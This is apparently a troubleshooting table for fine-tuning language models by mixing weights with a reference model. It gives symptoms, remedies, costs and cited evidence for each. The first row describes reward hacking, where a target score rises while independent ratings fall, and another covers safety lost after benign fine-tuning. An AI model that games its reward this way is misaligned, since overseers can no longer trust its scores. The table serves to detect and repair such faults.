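The procedure below checks for faulty rewards first, because mixing the models can hide them. A team should go down the rows, stop at the first one that matches its results, and test again after each change.

| Symptom | Remedy | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target score rose but independent ratings of the same answers fell | Correct the reward and restart from the reference model. Use a mix only as a stopgap, after testing it for exploits | A new training run, plus a judge or reward model for every answer | Fairly good that better rewards help, from Pyatkin and colleagues, Guo and colleagues and the CALIF experiments. The case for restarting comes from one very small model |
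| Answers are good, but a held-out ability fell | Find the last checkpoint that still had the ability and mix with it, starting at λ = 0.9 | One evaluation per checkpoint and per mix | Good for long context, variety and calibration, in several model families |
| Safety fell after harmless fine-tuning | Mix with the aligned model, never with the raw base, and include safety in the selection rule | As above, plus safety tests | Twelve combinations of model and task from Farn and colleagues, with incomplete recovery in many |
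| Every mix is worse than both models | Check the template and tokenizer, then try a plain mix near λ = 1. If that fails, retrain with a penalty on distance from the reference | A few evaluations, then a training run | Weak for language models. The retraining results from Wang and colleagues are for image classifiers |
| Mixes lie on the straight line between the two models | Choose λ by preference, or keep both models and send each request to the better one | Little for the first option; memory for two models and a way to sort requests for the second | One vision-language model, from Chen and colleagues. Nobody there tested sorting by difficulty |
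| Training on one task damaged another that the model also needs | Train on all the tasks together, and keep easy examples of the old ones | A new training run with data for every task | Good for SFT in one small model, from Zhu and colleagues. The value of easy examples comes from a single comparison |
| The target score and the held-out scores are both still rising at λ = 1.2 | Extrapolate a little further or train for longer | A few evaluations, or the rest of the run | Twelve chat models improved, though ExPO made answers longer when training had already taught the model to pad them |
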